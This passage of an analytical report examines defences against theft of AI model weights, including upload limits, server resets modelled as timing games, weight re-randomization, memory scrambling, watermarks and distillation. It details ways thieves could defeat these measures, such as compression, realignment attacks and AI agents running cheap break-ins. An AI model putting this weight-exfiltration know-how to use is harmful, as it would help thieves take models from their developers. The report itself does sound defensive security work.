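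A slow transfer also restores FlipIt's drop-out threshold. If a thief needs 50 days of access and eventually completes the theft, each day in control can be counted as worth a fiftieth of the copy. If the copy is worth 1,000 times as much as a takeover costs, a day of control is worth the cost of 20 takeovers, so k1 is a twentieth of a day. A thief who can't see the resets should then give up if they come more often than every 2k1, or 2.4 hours. If the company lowers the upload limit so that the thief can send only 2 gigabytes a day, the theft needs 500 days of access, and resets slightly more often than once a day are enough to pass the threshold.

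Compression weakens the protection from upload limits and resets. A thief who can shrink the 1,000 gigabytes by a factor of 16 needs only about three days of access. With weekly resets, a thief who breaks in at a random moment has a 55 percent chance of finishing in one visit, before the next reset. Resets add little unless the transfer takes much longer than one visit, so the developer has to base the upload limit on the compressed size. The formula also assumes that pieces sent months apart still fit together, which a developer can try to prevent by changing the stored weights.

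### Ways around the limit

An upload limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Greenblatt therefore imagined a data center with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where guards search everyone on the way out and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Even then, a thief might drill through a wall or hide something in the building during construction. He still thought forcing thieves to attempt this would be a big improvement, since they can't do it from another country. Anthropic added a goal for the physical security of data centers to its roadmap in October 2026, as it began to build more of its own.

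An insider may also be able to get around the limit by approving an exception or copying the weights from a system it doesn't cover. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights. But according to its February report, its protections aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel techniques. It defines sophisticated insiders as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

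The limit has to cover every place that holds the weights, including training clusters and backups. It also needs at least one exception, because the developer has to send the weights to each new data center. Greenblatt suggested carrying them there on a physical device. Other companies own many of the places that hold the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post, points out that Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds. A cloud company that controls the machines may also control the device that enforces the limit.

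An intruder who controls the servers can run the model on them without the usual monitoring for as long as nobody notices, and so may not need to move the weights. Greenblatt considered this much less harmful than a stolen copy, though still a serious problem. Resets work well against it because the intruder benefits only while in control of the servers.

Upload limits give small files almost no protection. Greenblatt expected limits to be less effective for a developer's weaker models, which are smaller and often produce more text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a team of about 20 people runs a public model with a private add-on of 10 to 200 megabytes. The team sends out about 0.7 gigabytes a day, so a thief sending data at the same rate could take the add-on in 20 minutes to 7 hours, depending on its size.

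Lastly, the calculations treat an incomplete copy as worthless. Brown and colleagues assumed that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, which is reasonable for a thief who wants to run the model straight away. But a competitor could learn something about the model's design from a few layers, and a thief with 90 percent of the weights might be able to train replacements for the rest. In the example with weekly resets, that thief could stop after 360 days instead of 400.

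## Changing the stored weights so that stolen pieces do not fit

A thief who needs months to copy a model's weights collects the pieces at many different times. The pieces make a working model only if they still fit together, so a developer can spoil a slow theft by periodically changing the stored weights. The model must keep working exactly as before, which rules out most changes but not all. Cryptographers solved a similar problem for secret keys in the 1990s.

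### Renewing the shares of a secret

Ostrovsky and Yung's 1991 paper *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* describes an intruder that moves from machine to machine like a virus. The defenders clean infected machines as fast as the intruder infects new ones, so it never controls more than a certain fraction at once, but over time it may visit them all. Splitting a secret among the machines therefore gives little lasting protection, because the intruder can collect the shares one by one.

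In *Proactive secret sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995) proposed a way to protect secrets that the owner can't simply replace, such as medical records or the formula for Coca-Cola. The secret stays the same, but the servers renew their shares of it at the start of each period, so a thief can't recover it by combining shares from different periods.

Suppose two servers split the secret number 7 between them, using a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right. The first server stores the height after one step, 10, and the second stores the height after two steps, 13. Anyone with both shares can calculate the starting height as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7.

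To renew the shares, the servers change the line's slope but keep its starting point, so that it now rises by 8 with each step. The shares become 15 and 23, and 2 × 15 − 23 is still 7. But a thief who copied the first share before the renewal and the second after it gets 2 × 10 − 23 = −3 instead of 7.

The real scheme works with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one share alone reveals nothing. It uses curves instead of lines when recovering the secret takes more than two shares. Every server contributes a random part of the tilt. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. If the shares are renewed weekly, a thief has one week to break into enough servers, instead of five years.

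In the earlier example of ten pieces, each with a 5 percent chance of theft per year, a thief had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of collecting all ten within ten years. If the owner renewed the pieces every year, the chance would be about 1 in a trillion, provided the thefts were independent.

The scheme works only if the servers erase their old shares, including any backups. An intruder who is on a server during a renewal counts as having broken into it in both periods. The same conditions apply to model weights, which are also harder to protect because a layer is a real part of the model and contains clues about how it fits with the rest, while a share of a key is a random number that is worthless by itself.

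### A matrix and its inverse

A model processes its input in layers. At the heart of each layer is a matrix, a table of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. If A is the first layer's matrix, B the second's and x the input, and nothing else happens between the layers, the output is BAx. The developer can multiply A by any invertible matrix T and multiply B by the inverse of T, and the two changes cancel:

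(BT⁻¹)(TA)x = BAx

In a small example, the input is (1, 1) and the first layer has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). The layer multiplies the input by each row and adds up the results, which gives 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4. The second layer does the same to (3, 4). At the end of the first period, the developer changes both layers using a matrix T with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), whose inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).

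| Layers | First layer's rows | Second layer's rows | After the first layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from period 1 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 3) | (3, 4) | (10, 15) |
| Both from period 2 | (5, 5), (4, 3) | (1, 0), (−2, 5) | (10, 7) | (10, 15) |
| First from period 1, second from period 2 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (1, 0), (−2, 5) | (3, 4) | (3, 14) |
| First from period 2, second from period 1 | (5, 5), (4, 3) | (2, 1), (1, 3) | (10, 7) | (27, 31) |

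The two versions of a layer are equally correct because they express the same calculation in different coordinates, like two maps of the same area with different grids. Choi's *Secret Coordinates* uses the same algebra for another purpose, to make published weights harder for strangers to edit.

In a real model, other steps often come between two matrices, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. T and its inverse then no longer cancel, so the developer has to find places where one matrix feeds directly into another, or create them by adding matrices.

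### Gauge refreshes

In December 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suggested protecting inference servers this way in an unpublished document, where he also called the idea "model rotation". The document's title used the term gauge transformation, which in physics means a change of coordinates that does not change the result. Brown and colleagues developed the idea and tested an attack on it in their 2026 paper on weight theft.

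In their version, a scheduler picks new random rotations every so many minutes, wipes the GPU's memory and loads the newly rotated weights. A rotation is a matrix that turns a list of numbers without stretching it. The rotations apply to pairs of matrices in the model's attention layers, which weigh earlier words by how much they matter for the next one. Each refresh starts from the original weights so that rounding errors don't build up, but this means the developer must keep the originals on a better-protected machine.

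Brown and colleagues say the rotations take little computation, but do not specify how often to refresh the weights. Loading the weights probably takes longer than rotating them. If loading a terabyte takes a minute or two, a server would be out of service 2 to 3 percent of the time with an hourly refresh, and 20 to 40 percent of the time with a refresh every five minutes.

The hope was that making pieces from enough different periods work together would cost a thief as much as training a new model. But rotations leave some properties of the weights unchanged, and an attacker can use these to bring pieces from different periods into a common form. Shlegeris had already described this weakness in 2023. When Brown and colleagues tried the attack on one layer of a model with 1.5 billion weights, the layer was working again after only tens of training steps. Recovering all the layers at once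 was much harder, and they didn't demonstrate a complete recovery.

They also tried adding noise to the weights. This increased the errors in realignment by nearly 50 percent and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 6 percent, but a sophisticated attacker could filter the noise out. They concluded that refreshes are not enough on their own, and suggested looking for transformations that nobody can undo efficiently.

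Even without the realignment attack, these refreshes would have to be very frequent. Each rotation cancels within its own attention layer, so a thief who copies a whole layer between two refreshes can combine it with layers copied in any other period. If a 1,000-gigabyte model has 100 equal layers, a thief who can send out 20 gigabytes a day can copy a layer in half a day.

### Models that nobody holds in full

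*Unextractable Protocol Models*, a May 2026 paper from the company Pluralis Research, avoids this second problem by tying each piece of the model to its neighbors. It considers a different kind of thief, a participant in a group of volunteers who train and run a model together over the internet. Each volunteer holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers. The volunteers hope to earn back the cost by charging for access, but nobody would pay if a participant could take the whole model. A thief could try to do this by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names until they had held every stage.

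At regular intervals, the holder of each stage generates a random matrix and its inverse and shares them with the holder of the next stage. Both holders build these matrices into their weights and then delete the matrices. Modern models also have connections that carry numbers past a layer's main calculation, and the matrices added there depend on the boundaries at both ends of the stage. For stolen stages to fit together, they therefore all have to come from about the same period.

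The team measured the cost on Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, with a change every 30 seconds. Answers took about 3 percent longer, network traffic rose by 0.1 percent, and the model needed 10 percent more GPU memory. (The paper gives 0.05 seconds for each change, which is only 0.2 percent of 30 seconds. The 3 percent would make sense if each of the model's 16 layers needed its own change in turn.)

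After 10,000 changes, or about three and a half days of service at one change every 30 seconds, the model predicted text practically as well as before. With 16-bit numbers, which save memory but are less precise, rounding errors eventually made the model unusable unless the holder of each stage kept a more precise copy on disk and applied the changes to that copy.

The method also works during training, where it added 1.6 percent to the time and less than 1 percent to memory use. Small models trained this way did as well as models trained normally. However, the team had to use the Muon training algorithm, because the widely used Adam keeps running statistics that can't be converted when the weights change.

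### How well the pieces resist repair

Let p be the attacker's share of all the machines, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and T the number of periods. The attacker's chance of collecting a matching set is then approximately

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

The 3 is there because anyone present at a change knows the matrix and can use it to convert a piece to the period just before or after. To make this harder, new participants have to wait two periods before they get a stage.

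Suppose a model has 20 stages with ten copies of each, and the attacker controls one machine in a thousand. By the paper's formulas, the attacker would have a 95 percent chance of collecting every stage within about five hours if the weights never changed. If they changed every 30 seconds, the chance of success in a year would be less than 1 in a trillion trillion.

This protection disappears quickly as the attacker's share grows. With 5 percent of the machines, the attacker could expect a matching set within about an hour. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's password at an AI company might control all the servers at once, so the tiny probabilities for a network of strangers don't apply to a company's own data center.

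The team also tested whether a thief could repair a mismatched set by retraining it. They assembled a copy of the Llama model in which no layer matched its neighbors. Before retraining, it predicted text about as badly as a model with random weights. Retraining it to a fairly good standard took at least 60 percent of the computing power needed to train a model from scratch, and a higher standard took at least 80 percent.

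These figures are encouraging but probably overstate how well the defense works. The attack was ordinary retraining, which does not use the properties that rotations leave unchanged. Brown and colleagues' realignment attack targeted a different set of matrices, so it may not work here, but someone should try an equally well-designed attack before relying on the 60 percent figure. A thief who could copy ten layers at a time would also have only a tenth as many joins to repair.

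Two shortcuts could take much less computation than retraining. If the same input passed through the model in both periods, an attacker could compare the results and calculate the missing matrix. The Pluralis team considers this impractical, because inputs keep changing and other participants could detect fake ones. Choi points out that an attacker may be able to undo a hidden change of coordinates by lining up the weights with those of a related model. An old snapshot in a forgotten backup would be ideal for this.

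All the tests ran on a single machine, and the design assumes that most participants are honest. The paper also acknowledges that if nobody can obtain the full weights, nobody can inspect them or easily shut down a model that turns out to be harmful.

### Hiding where the weights are

A developer can also make stolen pieces hard to assemble by scrambling the weights' positions in memory without changing their values. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) presents a program that does this for developers who rent servers in someone else's data center. Such a developer may trust its own software but not the hardware around it. An attacker might read the GPU's memory from a neighboring machine, or attach a probe to the connection between the GPU and the main processor. Ordinary software stores a model layer by layer in long unbroken stretches, so an attacker can easily turn even a raw dump of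 the memory back into a model.

CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters them across memory in two-megabyte pages, and fills the connection with meaningless traffic. In the two models for which Jain and colleagues give figures, the share of the weights stored in unbroken stretches fell from more than 90 percent to less than 3 percent. Moving the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. With the extra traffic, extracting 48 gigabytes took more than 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds.

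They also attacked the system themselves. They rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it. Their attack tried different orders of the pages until the model gave a correct answer, and the 32 pages in 64 megabytes have about 10^35 possible orders. An attacker who could tell from the numbers in the pages which ones belonged together would need far fewer attempts.

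CloakLM differs from re-randomization in two ways. First, it offers no protection against an intruder who controls the server, because the server has to know where each page is. Jain and colleagues exclude that case. Second, CloakLM moves pages without changing the weights on them, so pages copied months apart still belong to the same model, although the thief has to work out how to arrange them.

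### Why the refresh period matters again

In FlipLeakage, φ is the fraction of the attacker's progress that survives a reset. When a thief slowly copies weights that never change, φ is 1. Successful re-randomization would bring φ close to zero for an unfinished copy. It might not reach zero, because mismatched pieces saved the thief in a simulation up to 40 percent of the cost of training a model.

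With φ near zero, the thief has to send out the entire model between one refresh and the next. This puts a minimum time on the theft, the condition under which resets protect weights best. If the weights take up M gigabytes, the thief can compress them by a factor c and send b gigabytes a day, and the refresh period is δ, a thief can't finish as long as

δ < M/(cb)

In the earlier example, where the thief sends 20 gigabytes a day, weekly resets stretched the theft of 1,000 gigabytes to 400 days. If the company also re-randomizes the weights at each reset, the thief never has more than 140 gigabytes that fit together, so the theft is never completed.

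A thief who can compress the weights by a factor of 16, though, can still finish stealing them within a week. The company would then have to re-randomize the weights every three days, or every 90 minutes if the thief could send a terabyte a day. Re-randomization therefore depends on upload limits, and halving the limit doubles the longest safe time between re-randomizations.

The developer should refresh the weights and reset the server together, because an intruder who stays on the server through the change sees both versions of the weights and can work out how to convert one into the other. If the thief can realign pieces without such access, φ rises back towards 1 and the refresh period hardly matters. No published transformation has been proved to prevent such realignment, so for now a developer should set its upload limit as if all the stolen pieces fit.

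Re-randomization does nothing about a copy completed within one period, because all its pieces match.

### Marking the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three defenses and preferred the forensic watermark, a hidden message that the developer writes into the weights by changing some of them very slightly. It isn't meant to prevent theft, but they found that it was fairly durable and required few resources. Refreshes were reversible, and retraining a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress.

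The 128-bit message records when the developer marked the weights and on which server or in which data center. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second on a single GPU, so a developer could give every server its own mark and renew it often. To read the message, the developer needs to know which weights carry it and in what pattern.

In the test, Brown and colleagues marked one layer and then trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3 percent of the bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. The margin for error may be small, because a code of that size can reliably correct only about 7 wrong bits in 511, or 1.4 percent.

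If a stolen copy turns up on a public website or a seized drive, the watermark can show whose it is, which server it came from and roughly when the thief took it. Microsoft still lacked this kind of information about its stolen signing key after nine months. If every layer carries its own mark, the marks would also show when the thief took each part of a copy assembled over several months. The developer could then find the weakness that let the thief in, and would have evidence for a lawsuit.

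But a watermark doesn't alert the developer to the theft or stop anyone from running the model. The developer can read the watermark only by examining the weights, so a thief who keeps them private, or sells access to the model's answers, may never be found out. An intelligence service would have little reason to let anyone else see its copy.

Brown and colleagues also did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the watermark. They report no test on compressed weights, although compression is central to the theft they describe. To restore a compressed model's performance, they trained it on up to a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as in the watermark test.

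## How long weights must stay secret, and what to spend on

A thief who keeps a stolen model private may use it for years without being found out, but the copy will lose value as better models appear. Stealing the same weights next year may therefore harm the developer much less than stealing them today, though the difference depends on the kind of loss.

### A lost lead and lasting harm

A developer with the best model on the market can charge more than its rivals. A competitor with a stolen copy takes away part of that advantage, but only until it could have had an equally good model anyway. On this view, the developer needs to keep the weights secret only for a limited time, and any delay to the theft helps.

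The harm that a copy can do may last much longer. A model that can find security holes or help design a weapon can still do so after its developer has replaced it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a discussion of models whose weights anyone can download, the UK's AI Security Institute called the release of dangerous weights a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A stolen copy is just as hard to recall, so if the harm it can do never shrinks, the weights would have to stay secret indefinitely.

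There are two reasons to expect the harm to shrink after all. Defenders can use the time before a capability spreads to fix their systems, and a stolen copy adds little danger once criminals can download an equally good model for free. Some attacks already don't require a stolen model. In October 2026, the research institute Epoch AI listed an example on its page *Open-weight models*. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

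But some dangers can't be patched, and open models may not match every ability of the closed ones, for example if governments stop companies from releasing them. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, and warned that its figures don't predict whether open models will follow. A developer can roughly estimate how long its lead will last, but has no comparable estimate for the harm.

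### Discounting in FlipIt

Van Dijk and colleagues left discounting out of FlipIt, so control next year counts as much as control today. Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues (2019), in *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, put it in. Suppose the value of control shrinks at a rate r, so that after a time t it is exp(−rt) of what it was. If costs shrink at the same rate and both players move at exponentially distributed intervals, the benefits are

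attacker's benefit = α1/(α0 + α1 + r) − k1α1

defender's benefit = 1 − α1/(α0 + α1 + r) − k0α0

Each player uses their own r. When r is zero, these reduce to the ordinary FlipIt formulas. In the attacker's formula, r is added to the reset rate, so a loss of value discourages the attacker just as extra resets would. The defender also starts in control, when control is worth most.

The defender's best response is now

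α0 = √(α1/k0) − α1 − r

or no resets if this is negative. Against any given attack rate, the defender therefore resets less often by exactly r.

In the earlier example, a reset costs a week of control and a takeover costs a week and a half. Without discounting, the defender resets every 4.2 weeks on average and the attacker moves every 6.3 weeks. If the value of control halves every 60 days for both players, the discount rate r is 0.081 per week. At equilibrium, the attacker moves as often as before, but the defender resets every 6.3 weeks on average, and the defender's benefit rises from 0.36 to 0.44.

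For attackers, impatience has two opposing effects. It discourages attacks because they pay for a takeover at once but collect the gains over time, and it encourages them to attack sooner, while the resource is still valuable. Against a defender who never resets, the attack rate rises with r until r reaches 1/(4k1), then falls, and reaches zero at 1/k1.

That last point has no equivalent in the original game, where an undefended resource always attracts an attacker eventually, because a single takeover brings control forever. With discounting, all future control is worth only as much as 1/r units of control at today's value. An attacker whose takeovers cost more than that stays away even if the defender never resets. If value halves every 60 days, the limit is 87 days of control. Merlevede and colleagues consider this essential to a realistic model, since most attackers leave most systems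 alone. This deterrence also works against an attacker who can see the resets.

Discounting also weakens the case for regular intervals, since the general proof that they are best no longer applies. A periodic attacker still does better than an exponential one against exponential resets, but partly because its first move comes sooner on average.

The game can now have up to three equilibria, and whenever it has more than one, the defender never resets in at least one of them. In one example, the defender's value falls by 58 percent per unit of time and the attacker's by only 0.5 percent. If the defender never resets, the first takeover comes after 13 units on average, when control is worth almost nothing to the defender. The defender's benefit is 0.92 and the attacker's 0.88, better for both than either of the other equilibria. (A second example, with periodic moves, lists a benefit of zero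 for a defender who never resets. The paper's own formula gives 0.94, so there too both players prefer the equilibrium without resets.)

An AI developer that cares only about its lead over competitors gains nothing more by guarding the weights of a model it has retired. A patient criminal group or intelligence service may still want those weights. If the theft would harm other people, the developer's own payoff is a poor guide to when it can stop protecting them.

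### How quickly a leading model is overtaken

Epoch AI's release dates show that Anthropic and OpenAI took about ten weeks, on average, to supersede their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 70 days after that. OpenAI took 84 days to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and 49 to get to GPT-5.5. Both companies had newer models by mid-July, when *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared a new Chinese model with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Sol.

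A model keeps some value after its successor comes out, particularly to a thief who can't get the successor. The market value of a stolen copy falls much further when an open-weight model catches up with it. Epoch AI put the average lag of open models in general ability at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the first part of 2026. In its April 2026 evaluation, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. For hacking ability, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July, and Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October.

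The choice of test explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Companies can prepare their models for public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer gap is probably more accurate.

Most of these figures also measure past lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A developer needs to know how long its newest model will stay ahead, which may be longer than the usual lag if that model was a big jump.

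A secrecy period of 180 days is a reasonable middle value for the lead. For a smoother estimate, suppose a stolen copy loses half its commercial value every 60 days. It then keeps a quarter of its value after four months, an eighth after six and about 6 percent after eight. Stolen models have no published prices, so the 60-day half-life is a guess, but it fits the release dates and the lags.

### Copying the answers instead of the file

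A rival can also copy much of what a model can do without touching its weights. In distillation, a company sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used gray-market resellers to get around regional bans, and saved significant development time and money.

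At least one of the agencies' dates must be wrong. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until September 29, 2025.

Moonshot's case suggests how fast this route can be. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model partly on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. It announced Kimi-K3 on July 16, a month after yaroslavvb ranked Fable 5 first. Kimi-K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own tests, according to scaling01.

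Resets do nothing against distillation, because the copier is a customer and never breaks in. Upload limits don't help either, because five billion tokens take up only about 10 gigabytes, a hundredth the size of a one-terabyte model, and are sent as genuine answers that would pass any check. The agencies instead recommend watching for unusual accounts, subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, and sharing information between companies.

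For a model on sale, distillation shortens the useful secrecy period and limits what a rival would pay for the stolen file. Distillation can't copy an unreleased model or abilities that the developer blocks for customers, but a thief with the weights gets both. The secrecy period therefore has to start when the finished weights first exist. If the developer tests a model for two months before release, a secrecy period of 180 days from release becomes 240 days in total.

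### The chance of theft over a secrecy period

With a constant theft hazard h, the chance that someone steals a first copy within a secrecy period H is

1 − exp(−hH)

The table applies this to the earlier two-step attack, in which breaking in and copying the weights each take 10 days on average and every reset sends the thief back to the start.

| Secrecy period | Weekly resets | Daily resets | Hourly resets |
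|---|---|---|---|
| 70 days (until the developer's next model) | 82% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 180 days | 99% | 57% | 4% |
| 240 days (with two months of testing) | 99.7% | 68% | 5% |
| 5 years | 100% | almost 100% | 32% |

Resetting hourly instead of daily greatly reduces the chance of theft when the developer is protecting a lead that lasts six months. If the harm from theft would last five years, even hourly resets leave a one in three chance of theft over that time. To bring the chance down to 10 percent, the developer would have to reset every 2.8 hours for 180 days of secrecy, or every 17 minutes for five years.

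These figures assume somebody is always attacking. If thieves attacked only a tenth of the time, daily resets would hold the 180-day risk to 8 percent. With three independent groups attacking all the time, the risk would be 92 percent.

The hazard can also change during the period, and hH then becomes the sum of the daily hazards. *Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags, 2015) studies a newly deployed service whose attackers discover flaws at a varying rate. An attacker who waits for a better moment to use a flaw may lose it if an ethical hacker also finds it. For weights, the first weeks on new servers could be much riskier than average, and a copy is also worth most then.

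A fixed secrecy period treats a theft on day 179 as a disaster and one on day 181 as harmless. Discounting avoids this sudden change. A reset can't take a copy back, so setting the reset rate to zero and the attack rate to h in Merlevede and colleagues' formula gives the share of the copy's launch-day value that the thief can expect to get:

h/(h + r)

If the value halves every 60 days, the share is 68 percent with weekly resets, 29 percent with daily ones and 2 percent with hourly ones. If the value never falls, r is zero and the share is 100 percent at any hazard, because the thief eventually succeeds and loses nothing by waiting.

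### Faster resets, slower thieves or better alarms

A developer can reduce the hazard by resetting more often, by making each step of a theft slower, or by catching intruders before they finish. If breaking in takes m1 on average, copying takes m2, and the reset period δ is much shorter than either, then

h ≈ δ/(2 m1 m2)

Halving the reset period therefore halves the hazard, and so does doubling the time for either step. Doubling the time for both cuts the hazard to a quarter.

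For the alarm, suppose monitoring detects an intruder at a random time, on average six hours after they break in, and the company removes them immediately. The thief then has to break in again. The table shows the chance of theft within 180 days.

| Change | Starting from weekly resets | Starting from daily resets | Starting from hourly resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 57% | 3.7% |
| Reset twice as often | 92% | 35% | 1.9% |
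| One step takes twice as long | 90% | 35% | 1.9% |
| Both steps take twice as long | 72% | 20% | 0.9% |
| Alarm within six hours on average | 34% | 28% | 3.5% |

The alarm is by far the best purchase for a company that resets weekly, because it removes intruders who would otherwise have days to work. It is almost useless with hourly resets, which usually remove the intruder first. As a rule of thumb, an alarm that takes six hours on average to catch an intruder is as good as a reset every 12 hours, because the next reset is then six hours away on average.

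Resets work even against intruders that an alarm can't detect. Suppose an alarm reacts within an hour on average. If it can detect every intruder, the 180-day risk is 7 percent with daily resets and hardly changes without them. If it can't detect one intruder in five, the risk is 20 percent with daily resets and about 97 percent without any. A company that can't be sure what its alarm misses should keep resetting.

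More frequent resets are the best use of money while they are cheap, which mostly means automated. Hourly resets would keep a server offline 5 to 7 percent of the time if rebuilding it takes two minutes and loading the weights takes another one or two. Resetting every half hour would double that downtime to remove a risk of less than 2 percent over six months. Resets are also a poor use of money if they leave the thief's access or progress intact, or if the rebuilds create new openings.

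Slowing the thief down is a better use of money than resetting more often when resets are already frequent or the secrecy period is long. An upload limit costs little more to keep for five years than for one, while the developer pays for every reset. Having fewer accounts and fixing software promptly make breaking in slower, and a lower upload limit makes copying slower. The formula depends only on the product of the times these two steps take, so at equal prices the developer should lengthen whichever time is easier to double.

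### When attacks get cheaper

All of these figures depend on how quickly and cheaply thieves can work, and AI is changing both. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about attacks by AI agents in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen such attacks rise markedly since September. Attackers were combining hacking tools made for security testing with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agents exploit familiar kinds of weakness, but they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run.

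AISI's tests show how little an attempted break-in can cost. One simulates a 32-step break-in to a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through, and nobody was defending the simulated network, so these are prices for an attempt, not for a successful theft. But at these prices an attacker can afford many attempts.

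The cheaper an attack is, the more often the developer must reset to deter it. For a copy worth 1,000 times the cost of an attack, with two steps of 15 days each, a reset every 16 hours was enough to make attacking unprofitable. If attacks cost a tenth as much, the developer needs a reset every 5 hours, and if they cost a hundredth as much, every 97 minutes. With a one-step attack, the reset period would have to shrink in proportion to the cost. Low-value targets also lose protection when takeovers get cheaper, because in the discounted game, attackers leave a resource alone if a takeover costs more than all future control of it is worth.

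Faster attacks raise the hazard itself. If AI halves the time for both steps, the 180-day risk with daily resets rises from 57 to 96 percent, and the developer has to reset about every six hours to bring it back to 57 percent. If AI speeds up only the break-in, the risk rises to 81 percent. If breaking in takes no time, the theft has only one step, and resets no longer help if that step's length is exponentially distributed.

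The best argument for spending on upload limits is that AI can't send data through a connection faster than a separate device allows, even though it can find a forgotten password in minutes. It may still help the thief compress the weights.

Alarms are also worth buying for now. Martin reports that the agents make so much noise on a network that defenders can easily detect them. The NCSC warns that this may not last if the makers of future tools prioritize stealth, so a developer should test its alarms against quieter attackers before cutting back on resets.

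The NCSC also said that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its evidence comes from organizations of all kinds, many of them much easier targets than a leading AI company. Such a company must also expect state attackers, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these tools. The NCSC followed up on December 1 with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which extends the warning to all organizations.

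Defenders have AI too, and in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, NCSC head Richard Horne points out that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. But a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, as the $1,000 Firefox attacks demonstrated. A developer that rebuilds its servers every hour from a month-old image reinstalls every flaw that others have fixed since the image was made. It should therefore update the image before paying for more frequent resets.
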